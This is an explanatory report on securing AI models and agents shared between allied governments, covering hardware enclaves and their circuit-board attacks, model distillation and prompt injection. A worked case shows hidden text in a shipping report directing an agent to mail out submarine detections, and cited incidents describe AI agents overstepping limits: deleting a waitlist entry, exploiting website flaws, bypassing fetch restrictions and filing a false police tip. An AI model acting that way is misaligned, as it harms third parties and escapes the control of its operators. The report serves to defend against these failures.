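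The NSA therefore advises making algorithms replaceable, which engineers call cryptographic agility. A, B and C would each list every place where they check signatures, including gateways, aircraft and the provenance database. Each signature would include the name of its algorithm, and each checking program would read the permitted algorithms from a signed list that the partners can update together. Some equipment can't do this because the manufacturer fixed the algorithm in a chip. Sabin notes the NSA's warning that some protections stay in equipment for its whole working life, so before buying equipment, the partners should ask whether its algorithms can be replaced.

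A can also sign each release twice, using algorithms based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and a method that relies only on hash functions. B must require both signatures, because accepting either one alone would let an attacker forge a release by breaking only the weaker algorithm, leaving B less secure than with a single signature.

Anyone who learns to forge A's signatures in 2031 could produce a poisoned "version 5" and date it 2026. B can protect itself by recording the hash of every model in its own provenance ledger when it accepts the model, so that it can recognise the real version 5 without relying on the old signature. When the partners retire a signature algorithm, they should check the files they still use against the ledger and re-sign them with the replacement algorithm before the old signatures become forgeable.

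## Protecting models and data on shared computers

B could test version 5 because A had sent it the weights. A may be less willing to share its other models. Suppose A has trained a private classifier on recordings that it will not release to anyone, and wants B's analysts to use it on sounds they can't identify. A can give B the weights, host the model in its own data centre and answer B's queries, or run it on protected hardware designed so that neither country can look inside without the other.

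| | B gets the weights | A hosts the model | Protected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the model? | B, and anyone who breaks into B | A; B can imitate it by asking enough questions | Nobody, if the hardware works; B can still imitate it |
| Who sees B's queries? | Only B | A and B | Only B, if the hardware works |
| Who can change the model? | B can change its own copy | A, without telling B | Neither country without the other noticing |
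| Who can switch it off? | B | A | Whoever houses the machine; A can also refuse the key at the next start |

Handing over the weights is the only option that suits an aircraft with an unreliable connection, but it makes A's weights only as safe as B's security allows. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights. They recommended keeping copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and using protected hardware.

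Another common defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers, which protects large models much better than small ones. At one megabit a second, a language model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each would take more than 18 days to copy out. A sonobuoy classifier with five million weights of four bytes each would take less than three minutes.

If A hosts the model, the weights stay on A's computers, but A can learn from B's queries which sounds B's analysts cannot identify. A could also replace the model overnight, leaving B to rely on a version it had never tested. B can partly guard against this by sending the same few recordings every week and checking whether the answers change.

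### How confidential computing works

A computer normally has to decrypt a model or dataset to use it, and its administrator can then read the contents from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware that keeps the memory encrypted while the program runs. The main versions for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

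Suppose the machine is in B's data centre. The procedure has six steps:

1. Engineers from A and B read the program that will run the model, build it separately, and confirm that they get the same hash.
2. B's server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that B's administrators cannot read.
3. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
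4. A sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and that number, so nobody can reuse an old report. This signed evidence is the attestation.
5. A's key server checks the report.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key for the weights over a connection that only the protected machine can read.

The rule in step 5 is

release key if signature is genuine, and measurement = agreed hash, and random number = the one A sent

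If B's engineers add a line that saves the weights to disk, the measurement changes and A's server doesn't release the key. If A wants a new version that copies B's queries, B's engineers can see the change before they agree to the new version's hash. The measurement can't reveal a flaw that both teams missed when they read the program.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's system encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs. The person checking the machine gets a report from each kind of chip. The system covers the weights, prompts and generated text, so it could protect the planned agent as well as the classifier.

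### The chip maker and its government

A's key server accepts the report because the chip maker vouches for the key that signed it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works for Nvidia, which builds a secret into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. The checking software follows a chain of five certificates and uses Nvidia's online service to check whether any has been revoked. Nvidia could therefore certify a false GPU or revoke a genuine one. A network with no outside connection needs another way to get the revocation list.

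Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so American courts and agencies have more power over them than any ally does. If the chip maker in the hypothetical programme were based in A, A's government could order it to certify a fake chip. B's queries would then go to a machine that A could read, even though the machine had passed attestation. No such order is publicly known, and the company would probably lose much of its foreign business if one leaked.

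Buying from another country is difficult for now. Arm, a British chip designer, has a comparable design called CCA, but no production hardware was available when Sakurai (2026) tested software for it in *TEE Anchor*, and the tests used an emulator.

### Attacks with a circuit board

Makers of protected hardware have long acknowledged that it offers limited protection against someone who can open the server. Many users assumed that such attacks were too expensive to matter, because earlier research put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. In 2025 researchers carried out such an attack for far less, using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory.

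| Attack | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Attestation on Intel SGX servers with DDR4 memory, by extracting the signing key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Attestation on fully updated Intel SGX and TDX servers with current DDR5 memory; secrets inside AMD SEV-SNP machines |
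| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Protected memory and attestation on Intel TDX servers with DDR5 memory; it also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |

KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, named data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. WireTap and TEE.fail came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out that TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access, and that the attack then takes about three minutes. An outsider would find it hard to get both kinds of access, but a host already has them.

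Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without protection. In the invented programme, someone with such a key could send A's key server a convincing report from an unprotected computer and receive the weights. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that key theft also undermines protected GPUs. They passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, then ran the work unprotected.

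The attacks exploit compromises that the makers accepted to encrypt more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the older SGX design for personal computers covered 512 megabytes, while the server design covers up to a terabyte. In the server version, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the key. The processor also cannot check whether encrypted data is current or an old copy. The DDRop attack (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) makes the processor accept old data as new. The attacker needs one short visit to install the board and can do the rest through software.

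Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for the 2025 attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption was not designed to stop physical attacks like Battering RAM and WireTap, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption engine in processors already sold. Intel did, however, recommend a stronger integrity mode against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would also prevent some of what DDRop does, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the attestation of a virtual machine they had launched themselves.

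Intel is honest about what its product can do, but the product does less than the usual sales pitch claims, which is that customers need not trust the host. Buyers should also check how long their chosen version will be supported. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported in October 2026 that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX, with support for existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

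Some attacks don't require anyone to open the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from AMD's protected virtual machines. Updates can often fix flaws like these, so A's key server should also refuse any machine whose protective software is out of date.

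A genuine attestation can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on attacks in which a host silently diverts a connection to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected real products, including the system that processes private WhatsApp messages for Meta's AI.

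### When a partner has the machine

Intel and the researchers broadly agree that customers need to know who physically guards the server. To let customers check, Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each processor, using the unique number the maker gave the chip. The customer's key server then accepts an attestation only if the chip is on the list of certified chips. A key stolen from a machine outside the data centre would fail, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's chip number, which isn't on the list. The extra check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware.

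This would stop an outsider pretending to run B's data centre, but not B itself. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If B houses the server, the certificate proves that the weights are in B's building, but A wants to hide the weights from B.

A should therefore assume that a determined B could extract the weights from a machine in its possession. The hardware is still worth having because it protects against ordinary intruders and makes casual copying difficult. One of B's administrators could copy the weights from a normal server in a minute and perhaps call it a routine backup, but copying them from a protected server requires fitting a circuit board or running an attack, which would be very hard to explain to an ally. That deterrent matters more between governments that want to keep working together than between a company and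 an anonymous customer.

Moving the machine to A's data centre shifts the risk to B, because A could then attack the machine to read B's queries. The partners have to decide which loss would be worse. A can never recover stolen weights, whereas B can limit its loss by removing the date and position from each recording and not sending its most sensitive ones. A is therefore probably the better host for the private classifier, although the sound in a recording may reveal roughly where B made it.

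The partners could also share custody of the server. It would stand in a room with two locks, one for each country, and technicians would open the server only with both countries present. Each side would photograph the circuit boards at installation and fit its own seals and camera. This is expensive and slow, especially when a part fails at night, so it makes sense for a few machines with very valuable models. The partners would also have to inspect new parts before installation, since De Meulemeester and colleagues note that someone could plant an interposer during delivery.

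A could station its own server in B's country. Estonia and Luxembourg signed a "data embassy" agreement in 2017, under which Luxembourg houses a copy of all Estonian government data, according to CEPA. Estonia wanted a backup, but a similar agreement could give B a shorter connection to a server that only A's staff may open.

### Copying a model by asking questions

Even if the hardware is perfectly secure, B still receives the model's answers and can use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. B plays recordings to the original model (the teacher) and trains the new model (the student) to give the same outputs. Engineers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

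The probabilities contain much more information than the top answer. If the teacher gives a 70% probability to submarine type 1, 28% to submarine type 2 and 2% to a whale, the student learns that the two submarines sound alike and that neither sounds much like a whale. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested this method on handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

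They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about them from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. In the same way, B might learn something about a submarine that only A has recorded. Sonobuoy data is much messier than handwritten digits, so I expect a weaker effect.

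A rate limit caps the number of queries in a given period. How much it helps depends on how B uses the model. Suppose an aircraft monitors 40 buoys for six hours and sends a thirty-second recording from each, one after another. This produces

40 buoys × 2 recordings a minute × 360 minutes = 28,800 queries

in a single flight, or more than three times the 8,000 recordings behind the common model. Most would be empty sea and would teach a student little, but any limit loose enough for patrols is too loose to prevent distillation. If only B's analysts use the model, A could allow 50 queries a day. B would then need 160 days to collect 8,000 answers, by which time A might have a better model. However, analysts ask about the strangest sounds, and those answers may be worth the most to a student.

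A can also return less information with each answer, for example by giving only the most likely source and a rough level of confidence, such as "high" or "low". Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that people could copy several kinds of commercial model through their public interfaces, and that hiding the probabilities made this harder but didn't prevent it. Rounding also makes the answers less useful to honest users, because a crew deciding whether to drop more buoys would reasonably treat 55% differently from 90%.

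Government A could monitor for queries that don't fit the agreed use and investigate if government B sent thousands of slightly altered copies of one recording, or sent queries when none of its aircraft were flying. B could avoid both patterns by saving the answers from real patrols and training on them later, which would look to A exactly like normal use.

Monitoring also requires examining B's queries, which B wanted to keep private. On protected hardware, the partners can put the monitor inside the protected program and have it send A only a daily count and a warning when a pattern looks suspicious. B's engineers can read the monitor's code before they agree to its hash.

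A can't prevent B from learning from the model's answers. Limits on use make copying slower and give A some chance of noticing it. If B having a rough copy would seriously harm A, A should not offer the model for high-volume use. Otherwise, the partners can agree in writing whether B may train on the answers, and A can later check B's own models for the private classifier's odd mistakes as evidence of copying.

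### Britain's contract with Google

Governments face a similar hosting question when they buy cloud computing from a foreign company. In an isolated national cloud, the company's software runs on computers inside the country that have no connection to the company's public network. This stops outsiders from reaching the system over the internet, but officials still have to consider who can work on it from the inside.

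On 12 September 2025 Britain announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud to help its defence and national security staff share classified information with partners, especially the United States. The UK Government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says the Ministry of Defence's critical data "remains under direct UK control". Control of a cloud involves several separate powers, and the government gave details about only some of them.

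| Power | What the government announced | What Britain would need for direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Strict sovereignty and security controls | Storage in Britain, and British approval of every transfer abroad |
| Keys | No details | British officials hold the keys, in hardware that Google staff cannot open |
| Administrators | Google will recruit a dedicated team in the UK to manage the technology | British vetting, and a British official who approves and watches sensitive work |
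| Updates | No details | British staff test each update and can refuse it |

The claim of direct control is most believable for the data itself, if "control" means deciding where the data is kept and who may receive it. The claim is weaker for administration. Staff who live in Britain are subject to British law and can go through British vetting, but Google recruits and employs them. Control over their work therefore comes through a contract, and "direct" seems too strong a word.

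Control of the encryption keys matters because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities require American providers to produce data in their possession or control, even when it is stored abroad. If only British officials hold the keys and Google cannot reach the machines from outside, Google would have nothing readable to hand over. If Google's staff can use the keys, the location of the data centre offers much less protection.

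Updates could undo all the other safeguards. Britain may hold every key, but if Google writes the software that uses those keys, a malicious or compromised update could copy them and still carry a valid signature. British engineers can test updates on a separate system, as B did with version 5, but they can't expect to understand every change in millions of lines of code. Delaying an update is also risky, because attackers study published fixes to find the flaws in systems that haven't installed them.

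These problems don't make the contract a bad idea. Its main purpose is to share secrets with the United States, so American access to those files is intended. The risk is to British files that the United States is not supposed to see, and to files that a third country such as Australia shares with Britain. Britain could reduce this risk by keeping both kinds of files on a separate system with separate keys. The government could also make its claim much easier to judge by publishing who holds the keys and who approves updates, which would reveal little of use to an enemy.

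### NATO's clouds

NATO has to serve 32 governments, and so far its members have mostly bought cloud services separately. CEPA reported in 2025 that France had chosen Thales as its first defence cloud provider, Italy had asked Leonardo to study a cloud for its defence ministry, and Germany's public sector had hired Arvato. The United States uses Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. National suppliers reduce dependence on foreign companies but make it harder for allies to connect their systems. A joint programme that spans three clouds needs three sets of administrators and a gateway between each pair of clouds.

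Twenty-two allies signed a letter of intent in 2024 to buy a common cloud for classified networks. In 2025, CEPA found that it was still unclear who would build it or how. At that time, NATO was moving its unclassified office work to the cloud but was transferring restricted and secret information slowly. In November 2025, Google Cloud announced a contract with NATO's communications agency for an isolated cloud at the alliance's training and analysis centre in Poland, so NATO now has to settle the same questions with Google as Britain does.

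CEPA warns that an American company might withdraw from a project and still own the data, but also argues that Europe would lose by shutting out the most advanced cloud services. Microsoft supported the study, which is relevant to the second point, although CEPA says it keeps its intellectual independence. That point is still fairly strong, because a national cloud does not protect sovereignty if intruders can enter it.

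Encryption keys are harder to arrange for NATO than for Britain. If NATO's agency held a single set, its administrators could open every ally's files, and one corrupt or careless employee could expose all 32 countries' files. Each ally could instead hold the keys to the files it contributes on its own key server, which the encrypted format for shared files already allows. An ally that fell out with the others could then block access to its own files, but not to anyone else's.

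## Limiting what a shared AI system can do on a partner's network

Suppose A, B and C have now added the agent they planned for searching naval records and drafting reports. B's engineers checked its signature, ran it for weeks with imitation tools and found nothing wrong, but they tested only inputs they had thought of. In service, the agent reads documents that strangers wrote, and it has logins to B's records and mail. If the classifier makes a mistake, an operator sees a wrong answer and can question it, but the agent may act on its mistake before an operator sees it.

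Attackers can hide instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them, a technique called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the documents it consults as one sequence of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and information.

### How A's data could leak through B

A harbour company in C sends C's navy a weekly report on shipping in the straits. An intruder in the company's network adds an instruction to the report, in white text on the white page, for any AI system to collect recent submarine detections and send them to a mailbox "for verification". The mailbox belongs to the joint programme, but the intruder has stolen its password from a clerk in C. C's staff see an ordinary report and pass it on to B, where an analyst asks the agent to summarise it and compare it with earlier detections, many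 of which came from A's sonobuoys.

| What happens | Why the usual checks allow it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| C forwards the report to B | C's signature and label are genuine | The gateway keeps only text that a person would see on the page |
| The agent reads the hidden paragraph | The analyst asked it to read the report | A separate model with no tools reads the report and passes on only ship names, times and positions |
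| The agent opens 300 of A's detection records | The analyst may see all of them | A's key server releases only the records that the task needs |
| The agent copies A's positions into a message | The new text has no label | Software gives the message the strictest label of anything the agent has read |
| The agent sends the message to the mailbox | The mailbox is on the approved list | The analyst has to approve messages that leave B |

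Any one of these measures could have prevented A from losing the data, but A runs only one of the checks, at its own key server, and depends on B and C for the rest.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agency's copy of the Five Eyes guidance published in May, uses the term "confused deputy" for an agent with many privileges that is manipulated by someone with few. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

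An outside party reported a very similar leak in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a malicious file carried hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the user's folder and uploaded them to that account. The software that controlled outgoing traffic allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved. It now also requires the access token issued to that particular machine. B needs the same kind of check, because approving a server without one allows uploads to every account on it.

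### Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent that borrows its user's login can do everything the user can, and A's key server cannot tell which of them is asking. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, with keys that no other agent shares, and refusing any agent missing from a central register. A's server can then apply a stricter rule:

open the file if the analyst may see it, and this agent may see it, and the current task needs it

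Suppose the analyst may see 4,000 of A's records, but the task needs only 40. If the agent can open only those 40, a successful prompt injection exposes at most 40 records, instead of the 4,000 that the analyst's own login would have exposed. B's software should lock the list before the agent reads anything from outside, because if the agent could add records later, an attacker could make it do so.

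The agencies also want credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh permission check at every request, since an agent that checks only at start-up may keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn. If the agent's token lasts fifteen minutes, an intruder who finds it in an old log cannot use it. The agent should also be unable to raise its own privileges or pass them to another agent without a recorded approval and an expiry time.

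Separating untrusted text from commands is harder. The guidance recommends a clear order of priority between sources of instructions, but the model still has to interpret that order. A stronger design has one model plan the steps from the analyst's request alone, while a second model with no tools reads the report and fills in a form. The form also needs limits. A field for a ship's name could hold a short instruction, so the software should accept only names from a shipping register. This design suits routine summaries better than investigations, where the next step often depends on what the last document contained.

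Anthropic warns of another risk in systems with several agents. If the main agent treats a second model's output as more reliable than an ordinary document because it came from inside the system, an attacker who manipulates the second model can exploit that extra trust.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones, but a persistent attacker still succeeds. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself. Argon was also the most robust of the models attacked, resisting 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget tested. A foreign intelligence service could afford a large budget. If the partners build their agent on a public model, the service can also practise on that model without their knowledge.

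Four other studies measured defences added around the model. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces permission rules outside the model. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each use of a tool against written rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) restricts an agent, CoDA, to a workflow permitted in advance. In the table below, an adapted attack is one that the attacker adjusts to the defence.

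| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro | Fixed attacks fell from under 10% to 0%; adapted attacks reached 8.2% | Completed tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4% |
| Progent, with an open-weight model | 4.2% of fixed attacks and 2.6% of adapted ones | Completed tasks under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8% in a chat application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in office work; about 15 times as many model calls |
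| ContrAgent, with GPT-4o | Fixed attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1% | One fewer task completed; 0.16 milliseconds per tool call |
| CoDA | 0% of adapted attacks | Someone has to supply an ideal policy for each task |

The results come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. PIGuard seems a poor trade-off. It stopped every fixed attack, but adapted attacks succeeded about as often as fixed ones did with no defence, and the agent lost more than a third of its usefulness.

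Progent's value depended heavily on the application. It gave substantial protection in the chat application, where 58% of attacks succeeded without it. In office work, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, and using it halved the number of completed tasks.

ContrAgent's small performance penalty is encouraging, but *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* tested it by replaying recorded runs, so the attacker could not respond to the rules. CoDA's perfect score depends on someone having already worked out exactly what each task requires. That may be realistic for the sonobuoy agent, which does a few similar jobs every day, but a general office assistant would need a new policy for almost every request.

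Analysts can also reduce the risk by giving precise instructions. In a simulated bank, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when they specified the task fully. B's analyst should therefore name the report and the dates to search, and avoid requests such as "deal with whatever this report asks for".

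### Approval that people still read

The agent should need a person's approval for any action it cannot undo, such as sending data abroad or deleting a record. The Five Eyes agencies add that the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, because the agent can get this wrong.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard when people receive too many requests. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. It then reduced prompts by 84% by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could work freely on permitted files but had no network access. B could similarly let the agent search and draft freely inside a closed area and ask the analyst for approval only when something is about to leave it.

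The analyst also needs ordinary software to display the actual message and recipient, because a prompt injection that alters the message could alter the agent's summary too. An analyst who had asked for a summary of shipping would probably notice 300 submarine positions in an outgoing message.

Human approval doesn't help when the person giving it has been fooled. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked harmless but included a step that copied the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have worked, such as keeping the passwords out of its reach and blocking the outgoing request.

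### Logs and connections that partners can trust

If B alone keeps the log, an intruder with control of B's network can delete the evidence, and A has to take B's word for what happened. The partners can prevent undetected changes by linking the entries with hashes:

new fingerprint = hash of (previous fingerprint, new entry)

Every hour B sends its latest fingerprint to A and C. If anyone later removes or edits an earlier entry, all the fingerprints after it change and no longer match the copies A and C hold. A and C learn nothing about B's work from the fingerprints alone. B can encrypt each full entry so that only B and the country that owns the data can read it.

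A can also compare B's log with its own. If A's key server released 300 keys and B's log lists 40 opened files, someone needs to explain the other 260 keys. The Five Eyes guidance recommends using independent monitoring systems that check one another in this way and denying agents write access to logs.

Even a complete log of an agent's actions may not reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that when hidden text steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The log therefore has to record what the agent read before each action as well as the action itself. This makes the log large and sensitive, which is a good reason to keep it encrypted.

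The partners also need a way to disconnect one country without stopping the others. If an intruder is working through C, A and B should be able to close C's gateway, cancel its agents' identities and keep working. They can do this only if C has had its own accounts, keys and message queues from the start. If all three shared an administrator account, they would all have to shut down.

C can keep using the classifier on its aircraft because it holds a copy of the weights, and officers can still warn C about submarines by telephone. But joint training should pause, because with only two countries left, secure aggregation no longer hides their updates from each other and taking the median can't filter out a bad update. The partners should agree on these arrangements beforehand, since C may well be under attack when the others cut it off.

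### When no attacker is involved

An agent can exceed its limits just by trying to finish a task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. The user wanted a class but had not approved either step.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes more serious examples on real websites, some run by American federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. These services were ordinary websites, which is why a list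 of forbidden addresses is a weak control.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The tip included the sentence "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and the model left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. This is the responsible company's own assessment, but Anthropic notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

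The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. The 21% rate comes from a hacking exercise and is a poor guide to how an agent that drafts reports would behave, but the model did cross boundaries set by a government with considerable expertise.

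In three other incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in July, an outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open, though the models had been told there was none. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this contradiction may have led the models to doubt that the systems they reached were real. The company now asks partners to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. B should likewise instruct its agent not to open A's restricted archive instead of telling it that it has no access, because one mistake by an administrator in another country could make that statement false.

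### The Five Eyes guidance and the case for speed

The May guidance groups the dangers into five categories. The last column applies each to the invented programme.

| Risk | An example in the guidance | In the joint programme |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad rights to approve payments | The agent can open every record from A when it needs only 40 |
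| Design and configuration | A customer-service agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | An analyst loses clearance at noon, but the agent keeps working for that analyst until midnight |
| Behaviour | An agent with orders to maximise running time disables security updates to avoid restarts | The agent uses a colleague's login to make its report more complete |
| Structural | Agents accept another agent's invented output as true | A's agent treats a false detection in B's draft as confirmation of its own |
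| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide the cause | After a leak, nobody can establish whose agent opened the file first |

The agencies mostly recommend familiar security measures, and they want organisations to manage agents within their existing security systems. They advise giving agents little autonomy at first and extending it as evidence accumulates. Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which plainly excludes searching secret submarine detections.

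The advice is also hard to reconcile with the guidance's introduction, which says that agents already operate in defence and support mission-critical work. The guidance is written for government and industry generally, so armed forces may reasonably treat its limit as a starting point for a new system. They would then have to produce their own evidence for going beyond it.

The military argument for letting an AI agent search a partner's network is that it saves time. Suppose a sonobuoy hears a submarine travelling at 10 knots in an unknown direction. After five minutes, the submarine could be anywhere within a circle of about two square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 314. If the agent takes five minutes to find earlier detections that would take an analyst an hour, the crew has a much better chance of finding the submarine again. Anthropic makes a commercial version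 of this argument, that organizations lose more by not using agents as the agents become more capable. The company sells agents, but its point is fair.

The guidance nevertheless puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The partners don't have to choose between these for most of the sonobuoy agent's work, because searching and drafting account for nearly all the time saved and the agent can do both inside a closed area. If a person then takes twenty seconds to check the recipient, the submarine travels about 100 metres. The conflict is sharper for agents that defend networks, because waiting for approval could let an intruder spread. Disconnecting a computer is usually reversible, so B could let an agent do that without approval but forbid it to erase anything. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended explicit limits on what agents plan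 and do on their own, and a way to interrupt or halt them.

### Responding to an incident together

Suppose the message with A's detections has gone out. B is best placed to notice because it runs the agent, but A might notice first if its key server receives 300 requests in four minutes from an agent that normally opens 40 files. A should be able to stop releasing keys immediately, without asking B. A can also plant a few invented detections among its records, so that any message containing one sets off an alarm. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for its tests that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. B could use something similar, though no monitor will catch everything.

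B's duty officer then telephones A and C, because an intruder may be reading the programme's mail. The first call should come within the hour, even if B knows only which files left and where they went. A may have to move a patrol, so it cannot wait for the investigation to finish or for a legal deadline. By comparison, the White House said Anthropic told the government on 9 October about incidents it had discovered in late September, according to IANS. That delay of more than a week might be acceptable for a false tip on a website, but it would be far too long if a submarine's position had leaked.

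A needs the log entries for its own files, and C needs a copy of the report to trace the source of the hidden paragraph. B can withhold the analyst's other work. All three should handle the report as carefully as they would a computer virus. Anthropic says that when its staff shared the prompt from their password exercise on an internal chat system, somebody realised that other agents read that system too. B should send the report in a sealed file to a named engineer, through a channel that no agent can read.

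Engineers can then replay the incident on an isolated copy of the agent, changing one thing at a time. If the agent still sends the data after they delete the injected white text, that text was not the main cause. Anthropic used this method on one of its cyber security incidents. The model took offensive actions even when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The company published the transcript so that others could check its analysis. A joint programme could instead give a full record to a small team from all three countries.

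While the engineers work, the partners have to stop the agent everywhere. They first cancel its access tokens, which takes seconds and makes every connected copy harmless. Next they remove the agent from the signed list of permitted versions, so each country's computers will refuse to start it. An aircraft out of contact would miss both changes, so its copy should stop by itself unless it has received a fresh list within, say, twelve hours. Each country then reports how many copies it has stopped. The classifier is unaffected and can keep running.

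Returning to an earlier version of the agent would not help, since it would follow the same hidden paragraph. The partners have to find every copy of the report, including any notes the agent saved for later tasks. Wiping the agent's stored memory is safer than searching it, since Anthropic warns that an injection there can reload each time the agent starts.

Nobody can retrieve the leaked data, so A has to assume that an adversary has it and change its patrols. Before service resumes, the engineers test the repaired agent with the original report and many variants. Anthropic restarted external cyber tests only after setting new conditions for its partners, including a check before every evaluation that the test environment was isolated. A, B and C could also set conditions for restarting, with each country approving the restart on its own network. At first the agent would only search and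 draft, and an analyst would send every message by hand. C's connection would come back last, after C had closed the route through the harbour company and changed the clerk's password.

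## Keeping systems working when a partner or supplier withdraws

After the leak, A and B disconnected C to contain an intruder, and they later reconnected it. A country can also lose a system because a partner or supplier decides to stop providing it. C has worried about this from the start. Its navy now relies on A for training computers, decryption keys and new versions, and A supplied three-quarters of the recordings used to train the common model.

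### Five ways to lose a system

| What happens | How fast it hurts C | What C still has |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown: someone sends a command that stops the software, or a licence check fails | Immediately | Nothing, until C installs a clean copy |
| Refused updates: A or a company stops sending new versions and repairs | Over months | The last version, which gets worse as submarines and seas change |
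| Withdrawn data: A stops sharing detections or recordings | Within hours for detections, within months for training | A working model with less to work on |
| Revoked licence: a government forbids the export or use | Immediately for a hosted model | Perhaps a local copy that still runs, but without permission to use it |
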